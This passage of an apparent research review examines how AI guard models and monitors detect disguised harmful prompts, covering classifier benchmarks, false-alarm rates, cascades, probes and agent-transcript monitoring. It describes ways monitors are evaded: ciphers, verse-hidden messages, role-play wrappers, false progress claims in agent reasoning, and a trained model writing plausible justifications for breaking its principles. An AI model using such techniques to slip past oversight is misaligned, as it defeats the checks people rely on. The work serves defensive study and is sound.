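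Sharma and colleagues came closer than most to testing unfamiliar disguises. They built 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques and transformations that they had left out of the training data. With classifiers guarding it, the chat model blocked 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% on its own. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

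That is good evidence that the whole system copes with unfamiliar attacks, but weaker evidence that the classifiers track meaning. The transformations were new only to the classifier that reads prompts. The classifier that reads replies may have seen familiar text, and it did better on the held-out set than on the ordinary set. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of the unfamiliar attacks degraded the chat model's replies, making them look more suspicious.

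The classifiers also flag some forms on purpose. The prompt classifier's template instructs it to flag any attempt to teach the chat model a cipher, "regardless of the actual content of the cipher or encryption", and any conversation that is completely unintelligible. That may be a sensible policy for chemical weapons, where a missed case could do great harm and few honest users need a cipher. But it means that a high detection rate on ciphers doesn't show whether the classifier can read them. The 0.38-point increase isn't conclusive either, because ordinary traffic probably contains few harmless messages in the held-out disguises.

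In over 3,000 hours of attacks, no participant found a technique that worked on all ten test questions. This is the paper's best-known result, but it comes from an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

### HaloGuard's matched disguises

*HaloGuard 1.0*, released in July 2026, applies the pairing rule more thoroughly than the other guards discussed so far. The guard reads only prompts and comes in 0.8 and 4 billion parameter sizes. Its constitution has 2,940 narrow subcategories, and each harmful one has a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose, for example from committing arson to investigating it. Harmless examples make up 65% of the 1.26 million records.

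The developers then add two kinds of disguise. A language model rewrites prompts using more than 60 framing patterns, such as role-play, claims of authority and research pretexts. At least one of these patterns appears in 74,419 records. Software applies rule-based changes, such as encodings, look-alike letters and code blocks, to 210,396 records. Both kinds of disguise appear in 25,558 records. The developers use the same wrappers on the harmful and harmless members of a pair, so that the wrapper carries no information about the label. They include encodings to make common ones familiar "rather than to teach arbitrary decoding".

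They also keep each prompt, its partner, and all their disguises and translations together in either the training set or the test set, so that the guard can't recognise a test prompt from a training version of it. But the same kinds of disguise appear in both sets, so the test set doesn't measure how the guard handles a new kind.

Outsiders can't easily check the balance, because the counts come from the pool of data before final sampling and the released records aren't labeled by disguise.

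Across seven English benchmarks, the smaller guard had an average F1 of 90.9, while the best competing guard had 87.0. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger guard averaged 92.1. The developers give its false-positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another, and Astroware's model card, *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, lists the higher figure. When the developers reviewed 1,420 of the errors, they attributed 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms to wrong benchmark labels, so by their own judgment most of the false alarms were real errors.

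None of these results is broken down by disguise. WildGuard's test set, which includes adversarial prompts, comes closest to testing disguised ones. The smaller guard scored 95.9 on it, seven points ahead of the best competitor. However, the developers used almost 50,000 records from WildGuard's training set as style references and difficult examples, so some of that lead may come from familiarity with the source. They also didn't train a version with wrappers on only the harmful examples, which would have isolated the effect of adding matching wrappers to the harmless ones.

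### What happened when HaloGuard balanced languages

The developers saw imbalanced training data cause problems across languages. After an early version of the guard learned to treat Chinese script as a sign of harm, they translated both members of each pair into 46 languages. In one build, harmless translations came to dominate the data, and the guard caught less harm in English.

The next table gives recall and then the false-positive rate for the final guards.

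| Language group | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7% / 22.1% | 99.7% / 16.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 98.6% / 22.5% | 98.1% / 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 98.0% / 22.9% | 97.4% / 17.8% |
| European and Hebrew | 99.0% / 16.2% | 98.7% / 12.7% |
| Indic | 94.2% / 68.5% | 90.7% / 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 91.3% / 62.7% | 88.0% / 52.6% |

The developers conclude that false alarm rates in every language group are well above the English rate, but the English rate they use is the 4.3% from the English benchmarks. The table's own English row is 22.1%. Compared with that, the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group and the Arabic-script group are each less than two points worse, and the European languages are better. The overall averages match the table if it covers the 17 languages of PolyGuard's test set. In that case, the English row comes from the same test as the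 others, the Indic row is only Hindi, and the Southeast Asian row is only Thai.

On this reading, balancing the data largely removed the penalty for a non-Latin script, and something else went wrong in Hindi and Thai. The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. That can't be the full explanation, because the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for the European languages (26.7%). Astroware's model card also includes results, apparently left over from an earlier test, in which the smaller guard rarely flagged harmless text in any group but missed 52% of harmful text in the Indic group and 67% in the Southeast Asian group. Both patterns fit a guard that separates harmful from harmless text poorly in these languages, where the cut-off determines which error it makes.

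### A steep drop on new prompts

If a guard has mostly learned the forms in its training data, it should do worse on unpublished prompts. Richard Young tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, a November 2025 audit of ten guard models. The audit used 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Many of the new prompts present a request as corporate or research work.

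Accuracy fell for every guard in Young's comparison, but the published figures exaggerate some of the drops. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when there are few of them, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. The last column gives estimated recall on harmful prompts, assuming that each guard passed the ten new harmless prompts at the same rate as the public ones.

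| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Estimated recall, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 91% → 30% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% → 41.5% | 85% → 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 83% → 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 50% → 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 22% → 19% |

Llama Guard's 26-point drop almost disappears, but the three strongest guards still lose 39 to 61 points of recall, far more than chance could produce with 135 harmful prompts.

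Young recommends judging guards by the size of this gap, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B ranks first on that measure. But it correctly flagged only 49.9% of all harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so over a third apparently got no usable verdict. A guard that often fails to answer can look stable because it fails equally often on all kinds of prompts.

The stronger guards may have done worse on the new prompts because they had memorised the public ones, if developers trained them on those prompts or close copies. Young considers this likely but acknowledges that the audit can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since they avoid openly harmful words and Young chose framings that seemed likely to work. Some of them may not be harmful. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard that lets it through has arguably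 made no mistake. Annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts, but they may have applied a stricter standard than the guards do.

Two more sets of prompts would help separate these explanations: new requests as blunt as the public ones, and the public requests put into the new business framings. Guards should do badly on the first set if they memorised the benchmarks, and on the second if the framings are the problem.

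Bassani and Sanchez provide better evidence that guards memorise forms. When they changed only the wording of the attack templates, Granite Guardian missed far more harmful requests.

### Holding out a whole family

The decisive test is to leave a whole family of transformations out of training and then test the guard on it. The family has to be broad, because a guard trained on 24 letter shifts and tested on the 25th has already been trained on other members of the same family.

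The test needs three versions of the same guard. One trains on plain text only, one on every family except the one being tested, and one on every family. Each then classifies harmful and harmless texts in the held-out form. If $S$ is recall minus the false-positive rate on those texts, a simple measure of what carries over is

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{S_{\text{others}} - S_{\text{plain}}}{S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{plain}}}$$

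Suppose the family is verse. A guard trained on plain text separates harmful from harmless poems by 27 points, and one trained on every family, including verse, separates them by 80. If training on role-play, translation and ciphers but no verse gives 70 points, transfer is 0.81, and the guard has learned something general. If it gives 30 points, transfer is 0.06, and the guard has learned little beyond the forms it was trained on. Because transfer is calculated from $S$ instead of recall, a guard can't score well by flagging everything unfamiliar.

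None of the guard studies discussed so far reports all of this. Sharma and colleagues held many transformations out of training but give one result for the whole system and none for harmless text in the same forms. Pinneri and Louizos's consistency training reduced most flip rates in four styles absent from training, although a flip rate doesn't measure whether verdicts are right.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) shows that the procedure is practical. The paper covers attempts to extract a chat model's hidden instructions and leaves each of four attack families out of training in turn. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false positives. The task is easier than judging harmful content, though, because every attack has the same goal.

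Other results suggest that disguised examples are sometimes unnecessary. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence inside the chat model that rejected 96.4% of attacks when trained on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% when two kinds of disguised attack were added to the training data. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), detectors that read a model's internal state had average AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 on six unfamiliar attacks after training on undisguised unsafe prompts.

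Both methods use a model that can presumably already read most of the disguises, and transfer may depend on that ability. If a guard's underlying model understands verse, training on plain text and role-play might be enough for the guard to flag harmful verse. If the model can't read a particular cipher, examples in other ciphers are unlikely to help, and examples in that cipher may only teach the guard to flag anything written in it.

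A good result against one unfamiliar family of attacks doesn't guarantee a good result against another, so the choice of held-out family also matters. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter guard against two automated attack methods. The first tried 720 candidate prompts per request and succeeded in 3% of attempts, while the second typically tried only 24 and succeeded in 19%.

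### When harmless text looks harmful

A guard can react to much smaller features than a disguise. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave six guards a blank message, then one containing only the word "unsafe". The table shows the probability each guard assigned to "safe".

| Guard model | Blank message | The word "unsafe" |
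|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |

One word lowered every score, but it changed the verdict of only two guards at a cut-off of 50%. A third guard had already classed the blank message as unsafe. Several of these guards are trained to give "unsafe" as an answer, so the word may have prompted that answer directly, without the guard treating it as a sign of harmful content. A better test would use ordinary words that are common in harmful requests, such as "poison" in a question about houseplants.

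Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with context. They gave three versions of Llama Guard an empty response, which can't be harmful, after either a safe or an unsafe prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave the empty response an average 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16% after unsafe ones. The guard was evidently classifying the prompt instead of the response.

These scores would be less of a problem if guards were unsure when they were wrong. To check this, Liu and colleagues sorted verdicts into bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

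$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ verdicts fall in band $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that are correct. It is zero if verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise in every other band. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9%. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. An operator therefore can't count on sending only the uncertain cases to a human reviewer, since many mistakes will not look uncertain.

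Results on harmless fiction and role-play vary with the type. Judges rarely flagged the harmless fan fiction in Luo and colleagues' study, but MD-Judge flagged most of the safe requests that Bassani and Sanchez placed in role-play templates written to manipulate chat models. Training on such attacks without harmless counterparts could explain many of those flags. HaloGuard's developers try to prevent this error with a category of harmless prompts that use role-play, claims of authority and similar framings, but they don't report how often the guard flags them.

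The best-known evidence on dialect predates guard models. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English. The unfamiliar styles in Pinneri and Louizos's newer test, such as pirate talk, are caricatures, so the flipped verdicts are only weak evidence of how guards treat real speech.

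Dialect also shows a limit of matched disguises. Sap and colleagues traced the bias partly to the human labels, and annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they were told its likely dialect. If annotators wrongly mark harmless sentences in a dialect as offensive, adding more sentences in that dialect will not help, because annotators will mislabel those too.

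## Does it help if the monitor is more capable or also sees the prompt?

A more capable monitor can help when a weaker one can't interpret a disguised text, as seems to be the case for most guard models with ciphers. Showing the monitor the whole conversation can help when the text alone doesn't contain enough information for even a perfect reader to determine its meaning. Both approaches cost more to run, and extra context sometimes makes a monitor less accurate.

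### General models against specialised systems

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialised products with six general models used as prompted monitors. They collected 330 harmful and 330 harmless prompts and built 4,165 disguised harmful prompts, about 85% of them based on role-play and fiction templates. The general models received a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The table shows some of the results, from early 2025.

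| Monitor | Recall, plain | Recall, disguised | False-positive rate, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 90% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76% | 61% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 86% | 80% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 67% | 78% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 80% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 5% | 55% | 0.6% |

LLM Guard caught most of the disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones, so it must have been detecting the disguise. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are built to detect attempts to manipulate a model, so missing plain requests is not a failure at that task. NeMo did best among the specialised products, but it is GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so it is also a general model.

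Mariaccia and colleagues' comparison is too narrow to establish their conclusion that detecting misuse depends mainly on general ability. They tested only one content guard, Llama Guard 4, which caught an average of 63% of plain harmful requests, and they didn't try it on disguised ones. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage because it drafted the labels, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones. The false-positive rates don't cover harmless requests in disguise. The researchers tested some, but left them out of the overall score because a suspicious wrapper makes even a harmless question ambiguous.

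They also found that general models often answer requests that the same models classify as harmful when asked to judge them separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with up to 30% of such requests and Mistral Large with more than half. A second call that only asks the same model to judge the request could therefore catch some of the harmful requests that the first call would answer.

### Harmless requests in the same disguise

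*BELLS-O*, the successor to that benchmark, covers 33 systems and includes more content guards. On plain requests, the general models no longer have an advantage. Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 74%.

The benchmark's disguised-request test applies the same disguises to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests. This table gives the median recall, then the median false-positive rate, for 14 general models and five dedicated detectors of jailbreaks and injections.

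| Disguise | General models | Dedicated detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings | 91% / 2% | 55% / 43% |
| Low-resource languages | 80% / 0% | 17% / 8% |
| Altered key words | 91% / 0.5% | 38% / 51% |
| Role-play, fiction and claims of authority | 86% / 17% | 71% / 70% |
| Code-like structures | 96% / 44% | 89% / 82% |
| Hidden among harmless questions | 89% / 1% | 7% / 5% |
| Letters drawn with characters | 10% / 0.5% | 43% / 44% |

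With most of these disguises, general models separate harmful from harmless requests well, while the detectors mostly flag both or pass both. The main exception for general models is text drawn with characters, which almost no monitor could read. The two detectors that caught most of the harmful requests drawn this way also flagged at least 88% of the harmless ones. Code-like structures also caused many false alarms, but some of them include instructions to drop the model's safety rules, so flagging them is not clearly a mistake.

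General models differ widely around the medians. On encoded text, GPT-5.2 flagged 94% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, like monitor C in the worked example. GPT-5 mini flagged 29% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, like monitor B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99.5% of harmful requests and 92% of harmless ones, like monitor A. The benchmark counts a block by the provider as a harmful verdict, so some of Claude's flags may have come from Anthropic's separate classifiers, which flag ciphers on purpose. Even so, high recall doesn't prove that a very capable model judged the content.

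The harmless requests are also easy to recognize because they cover everyday subjects and aren't matched to the harmful requests by topic. A monitor that recovers only a few words could often tell the two groups apart. WildJailbreak has subtler harmless prompts, and GPT-5.2 flagged 32% of them and 99% of the harmful ones.

The benchmark did not test content guards such as Qwen3Guard or WildGuard on the disguised requests, so it doesn't show whether general models beat them there. A rough comparison is possible on WildJailbreak, where recall exceeded the false-positive rate by 66 points for GPT-5.2 and 72 points for Grok 4.1 Fast. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the gap was 50 points in Mishra and colleagues' results, which used a different sample. General models probably have an advantage over that older guard, but a much smaller one than over the dedicated detectors.

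### Is a larger or newer model a better monitor?

*BELLS-O* says that greater capability reduces false alarms but not misses. Taken together, the two rates, averaged over the benchmark's jailbreak datasets, support a somewhat different conclusion.

| Change of model | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 77% → 78% | 26% → 14% | 51 → 63 points |
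| Ministral 3B → 14B | 74% → 68% | 29% → 10% | 45 → 59 points |
| gpt-oss 20B → 120B | 67% → 88% | 9% → 15% | 58 → 74 points |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 91% → 86% | 16% → 13% | 75 → 74 points |

In three of the four pairs, the newer or larger model was 12 to 15 points better at separating harmful from harmless requests. The improvement appeared as fewer misses or fewer false alarms, depending on how readily each model flags. GPT-5.4 simply flagged less than GPT-5.2. The gpt-oss comparison is the least certain, because the smaller model gave no usable verdict on about a quarter of the prompts.

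Capability matters less when comparing models from different developers. Ministral 3B, a very small model, caught 93% of plain harmful requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 74%. Claude's instructions caused part of its shortfall. In a separate test, a longer prompt raised its accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but made GPT-5.2 less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 65% of the harmful requests but 92% of the harmful replies to nearly the same set of requests. It could evidently recognise these subjects as harmful, so it probably missed many of the requests because it applied a different standard for what makes a question harmful.

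Part of Ministral's early lead came from surface form. It scored about 97% in a first run, when many test prompts were the unedited output of another model from the Mistral family. After the researchers paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while no other monitor's score changed much. Ministral had apparently been detecting traces of the other Mistral model's writing style.

### What theory says about weaker filters

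*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, for some language models no prompt filter can separate all harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model.

Even so, a small guard won't necessarily fail on poems, Swahili or role-play. The proof concerns specially constructed models, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge may behave in contrived ways, and prompts whose harmful content takes a long computation to uncover. Ordinary disguises don't require such a computation, and a small model with the right training may read them easily. The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible prompt, but experiments are still needed to measure how often a particular guard misses a particular disguise.

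### When the reply doesn't contain its own meaning

Suppose a user asks a chat model to call a surprise party "the audit" and the presents "the forms". The model later writes, "Bring the forms to the audit at seven." Even a very intelligent reader who sees only that reply will think it is about office work.

A monitor that reads only the reply $r$ gives it a score $m(r)$. If the same reply could appear in a conversation about a party, $p_1$, or in one about a real audit, $p_2$, it gets the same score in both. On pairs like this, the monitor's recall equals its false-positive rate at every cut-off. A monitor that also reads the conversation can give the reply two different scores, $m(p_1, r)$ and $m(p_2, r)$.

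Showing the monitor the prompt helps only if it includes the part of the conversation that fixed the meaning. If two people agreed on a code by telephone, no monitor would have a record of the agreement to read. Many disguised replies, however, use a standard encoding and contain all the information needed to decode them. A monitor that fails on these isn't capable enough, and showing it the prompt may not help.

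### Why Anthropic combined the two checks

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, and some harmful replies looked harmless without the prompt. Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al., ICLR 2026) describes how harmful content could also get past this design in pieces that each looked harmless.

Such disguises also made the chat model less useful. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of the questions on a difficult science test in plain form, but only 32% and 49% under two of the attacks. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

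The researchers made the exchange classifier by giving the existing prompt classifier the reply as well as the prompt, with no special training. They then paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
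|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate classifiers. But if both systems had been equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in their favour only about 4% of the time, though the later tests used different questions and rewards.

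The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of reading the prompt. The old reply classifier was smaller than the model that replaced it, so the monitor became more capable at the same time as it gained access to the prompt. The two systems also protected different chat models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference. A cleaner test would run the same classifier on the same replies with and without their prompts.

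### How the cascade cuts the cost

A cascade runs its cheaper classifier on every exchange. If that costs $c_1$, the second classifier costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ of exchanges goes on to it, the average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The average compute was therefore about 1.3 times that of the first classifier alone, or 43% of that needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for over three-quarters of this average, so reducing its compute was the obvious next step.

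The final system uses a linear probe for the first stage, so $c_1$ is close to zero. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average cost is about 5.5% of $c_2$, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the total at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Training the probe posed a problem because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to call those harmful too. The researchers therefore gave each position $t$ a weight that depends on the probe's own smoothed score there, $\bar{z}_t$:

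$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the probe can give the opening of a harmful reply a low score with little penalty. In a harmless exchange, any position with a high score gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

When the probe refers an exchange, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it. The final score is a weighted average of the two, 55% probe and 45% classifier. On about 7,000 stored attack attempts, the pair did better than either one alone and better than two ordinary classifiers together. The probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than a second text classifier's did. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

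### How good is the final system?

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a method that drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody in the paid programme found such a method against the earlier two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final system therefore indicates how hard it is to break, and may not hold against stronger attackers.

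The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the system recorded verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic describes it as an 87% reduction from the original classifiers, whose published rate was 0.38%. But the researchers measured the separate classifiers again for the new paper and got 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. The traffic was unlabeled, so some of these refusals may have been correct.

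These figures are strong evidence that a monitor can be robust, cheap to run and rarely intrusive at once, at least for one narrow group of subjects. They are less direct evidence of whether a monitor tracks meaning, because the paper reports no separate false-positive rate for harmless questions that are disguised.

### Agent transcripts without the tell-tale words

Monitors of AI agents usually receive plenty of information, sometimes including the agent's written reasoning, but they still have to work out what the agent's steps would accomplish together. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 plans for tasks such as university admissions, half of them leading to an unethical act. The researchers replaced wording that hinted at a hidden purpose and cut each unethical plan off before the first openly unethical step, so the monitor had to predict where the plan was leading.

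Gemma 3 27B, a general model, had an F1 of 0.84. People scored 0.91 on a sample, after the researchers excluded annotators who did very badly. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored between 0.18 and 0.26. If they raised few false alarms, those scores mean they flagged only about 10% to 15% of the unethical plans. The low scores are partly due to a mismatch of tasks, because guard models classify the text they are given and each remaining step looks acceptable.

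The paper also reports that letting models reason before answering lowered their scores. The smallest Qwen3 model's F1 fell from 0.667 to 0.585, but flagging every plan would also score 0.667, so the model may have judged plans better despite its lower score. The drop of 0.208 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is stronger evidence that reasoning hurt performance.

*PreAct-Bench* doesn't compare verdicts before and after the change of wording. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closest to doing so. It uses 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning but kept every action and screenshot the same. Nine models then judged whether the agent had completed its task.

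Rewriting the reasoning in a more confident tone raised the share of failed tasks that judges called successful by 5 to 10 percentage points. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Making the reasoning sound careful and methodical had relatively little effect, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the increases. Tone and content weren't fully separated, though. One "confident" rewrite includes a claim of progress, that a step moves the agent efficiently towards relevant results.

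Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of false claims on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. Removing the reasoning prevents this kind of manipulation, but it also made judges miss more real successes, by up to 13 points, evidently because the reasoning helps them understand the actions.

These judges were rating success, so the results don't show how often a safety monitor would change its verdict. No published study seems to have reworded an agent's reasoning around fixed harmful and harmless actions and then measured both recall and false positives. Frontier models stayed steady when Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated users' requests, but the agents' notes stayed the same, so this didn't test the effect of rewording them.

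### When extra context misleads the monitor

Even a model's unedited reasoning can mislead a safety monitor. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B to behave in particular ways, such as complying with harmful requests, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model increasingly broke the principles and wrote plausible justifications for doing so.

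In a growing number of cases, the original Llama 3 8B, used as the monitor, recognised a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer when it could also read the reasoning. With the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, this happened in at most two of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll don't report how often the reasoning helped the small monitor catch something it would have missed, so the net effect of showing it the reasoning is unknown. But a small monitor seems more likely to accept a bad argument, which is a reason to increase a monitor's ability along with the amount of context it receives.

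A monitor's verdict can also depend on where an action appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and other actions. Each action appeared either in a user message in a new conversation or as something the model itself had just produced. The models tended to rate the same actions of their own as safer and more correct in the second format. In one test, that format made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files.

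Models were also worse at telling whether their own code was correct when it appeared in their own turn. AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same turn. More reasoning did not reliably help. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, so the conversation format seems to matter more than the stated authorship.

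The bias was much weaker when the actions came from another model or a person. Standard tests use stored examples of that kind, so they can make a self-monitoring agent look more reliable than it is. Developers can avoid much of the problem by having each action judged in a new conversation, even by the same model.

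## Can the watched model's internal state reveal disguised content?

A chat model that can act on a disguised message must already have understood it, so the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, may carry the meaning that the visible text hides. A monitor that reads those activations would not have to learn ciphers, Swahili or verse separately, as a monitor that reads only the text would.

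Two studies of ciphers suggest that the watched model's internal state can reveal disguised content once the model has learned to decode the text. They provide weaker evidence that a probe can separate harmful text from harmless text on the same subject in the same cipher.

### A probe with two numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the first number, $a_1$, rises when the model recognises dangerous content, and the second, $a_2$, is 1 for text in cipher and 0 for plain text. (Numbers in real models rarely have such tidy meanings.) If a developer trains a probe only on plain text, $a_2$ is always 0, so the probe has no reason to give it any weight. Say the probe learns weights of 4 and 0 and an offset of −2. A harmful request in a cipher that the model can read might have activations of 0.9 and 1, which gives

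$$z = (4 \times 0.9) + (0 \times 1) - 2 = 1.6, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.6}} \approx 0.83$$

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe flags the request. If another developer adds enciphered examples to the training data, and all of them are harmful, the resulting probe treats the cipher as a sign of harm and gives the second number a weight of 4 as well.

| Text | Activations | Probe trained on plain text | Probe also trained on harmful ciphers |
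|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 0.9, 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Harmless, plain | 0.1, 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Harmful, in a cipher the model can read | 0.9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.996 |
| Harmless, in a cipher the model can read | 0.1, 1 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Either kind, in a cipher the model can't read | 0.3, 1 | 0.31 | 0.96 |

Only the first probe responds to content. The second makes the same error as monitor A, flagging everything in cipher, including text the model can't read.

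### Protecting a fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. A customer could teach the model a private cipher this way and then get harmful answers in that cipher. Ordinary text filters may not recognise those answers.

Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested a linear probe as a defence. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 70B on ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about proteins, and others on seven ciphers. Five of the ciphers replace each character with another letter or with numbers, and two hide the message inside innocent-looking lines of verse. A single probe read the last token's activations at a middle layer in every copy. They included four of the ciphers in its training data and kept the other three for testing.

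They compared the probe with three monitors that read text: OpenAI's moderation service, a Claude Sonnet model from 2024 prompted to act as a monitor, and the fine-tuned copy itself, instructed to judge the input. The table shows the share of harmful enciphered prompts that each flagged, for the three new ciphers and the verse cipher that the probe had seen in training.

| Monitor | Scrambled alphabet (new) | Grid code (new) | Verse, first version | Verse, second version (new) |
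|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned copy | 99.7% | 99.7% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

The two prompted monitors did as well as the probe, or slightly better, on visibly enciphered text. The probe's advantage comes entirely from the verse, where a reader who doesn't know the trick sees nothing suspicious. The fine-tuned copy also caught more of the verse than Claude did, perhaps because it had learned how to read the hidden message. It seems less likely that the copy was just readier to flag text in general, since the copies trained on ordinary tasks were at least as accurate as Claude on all seven ordinary test sets. But the study doesn't report how often the copies trained on ciphers raised false alarms.

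That gap affects every figure in the table, because all the enciphered test prompts were harmful. Youstra and colleagues deliberately left harmless use of those copies undefined. Both prompted monitors were also instructed to look for encoded content, and Claude was instructed to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. Claude could therefore have flagged every enciphered prompt without understanding it.

The probe could have used a similar shortcut. In the published training procedure, the harmful examples come from copies of the model trained on ciphers, and the harmless ones from copies trained on ordinary tasks. A probe could separate the two groups by detecting a cipher or traces that the malicious fine-tuning left in the model. Detecting either would help a company stop customers who do this kind of fine-tuning, but it wouldn't show that the probe responds to meaning.

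### What the new ciphers show

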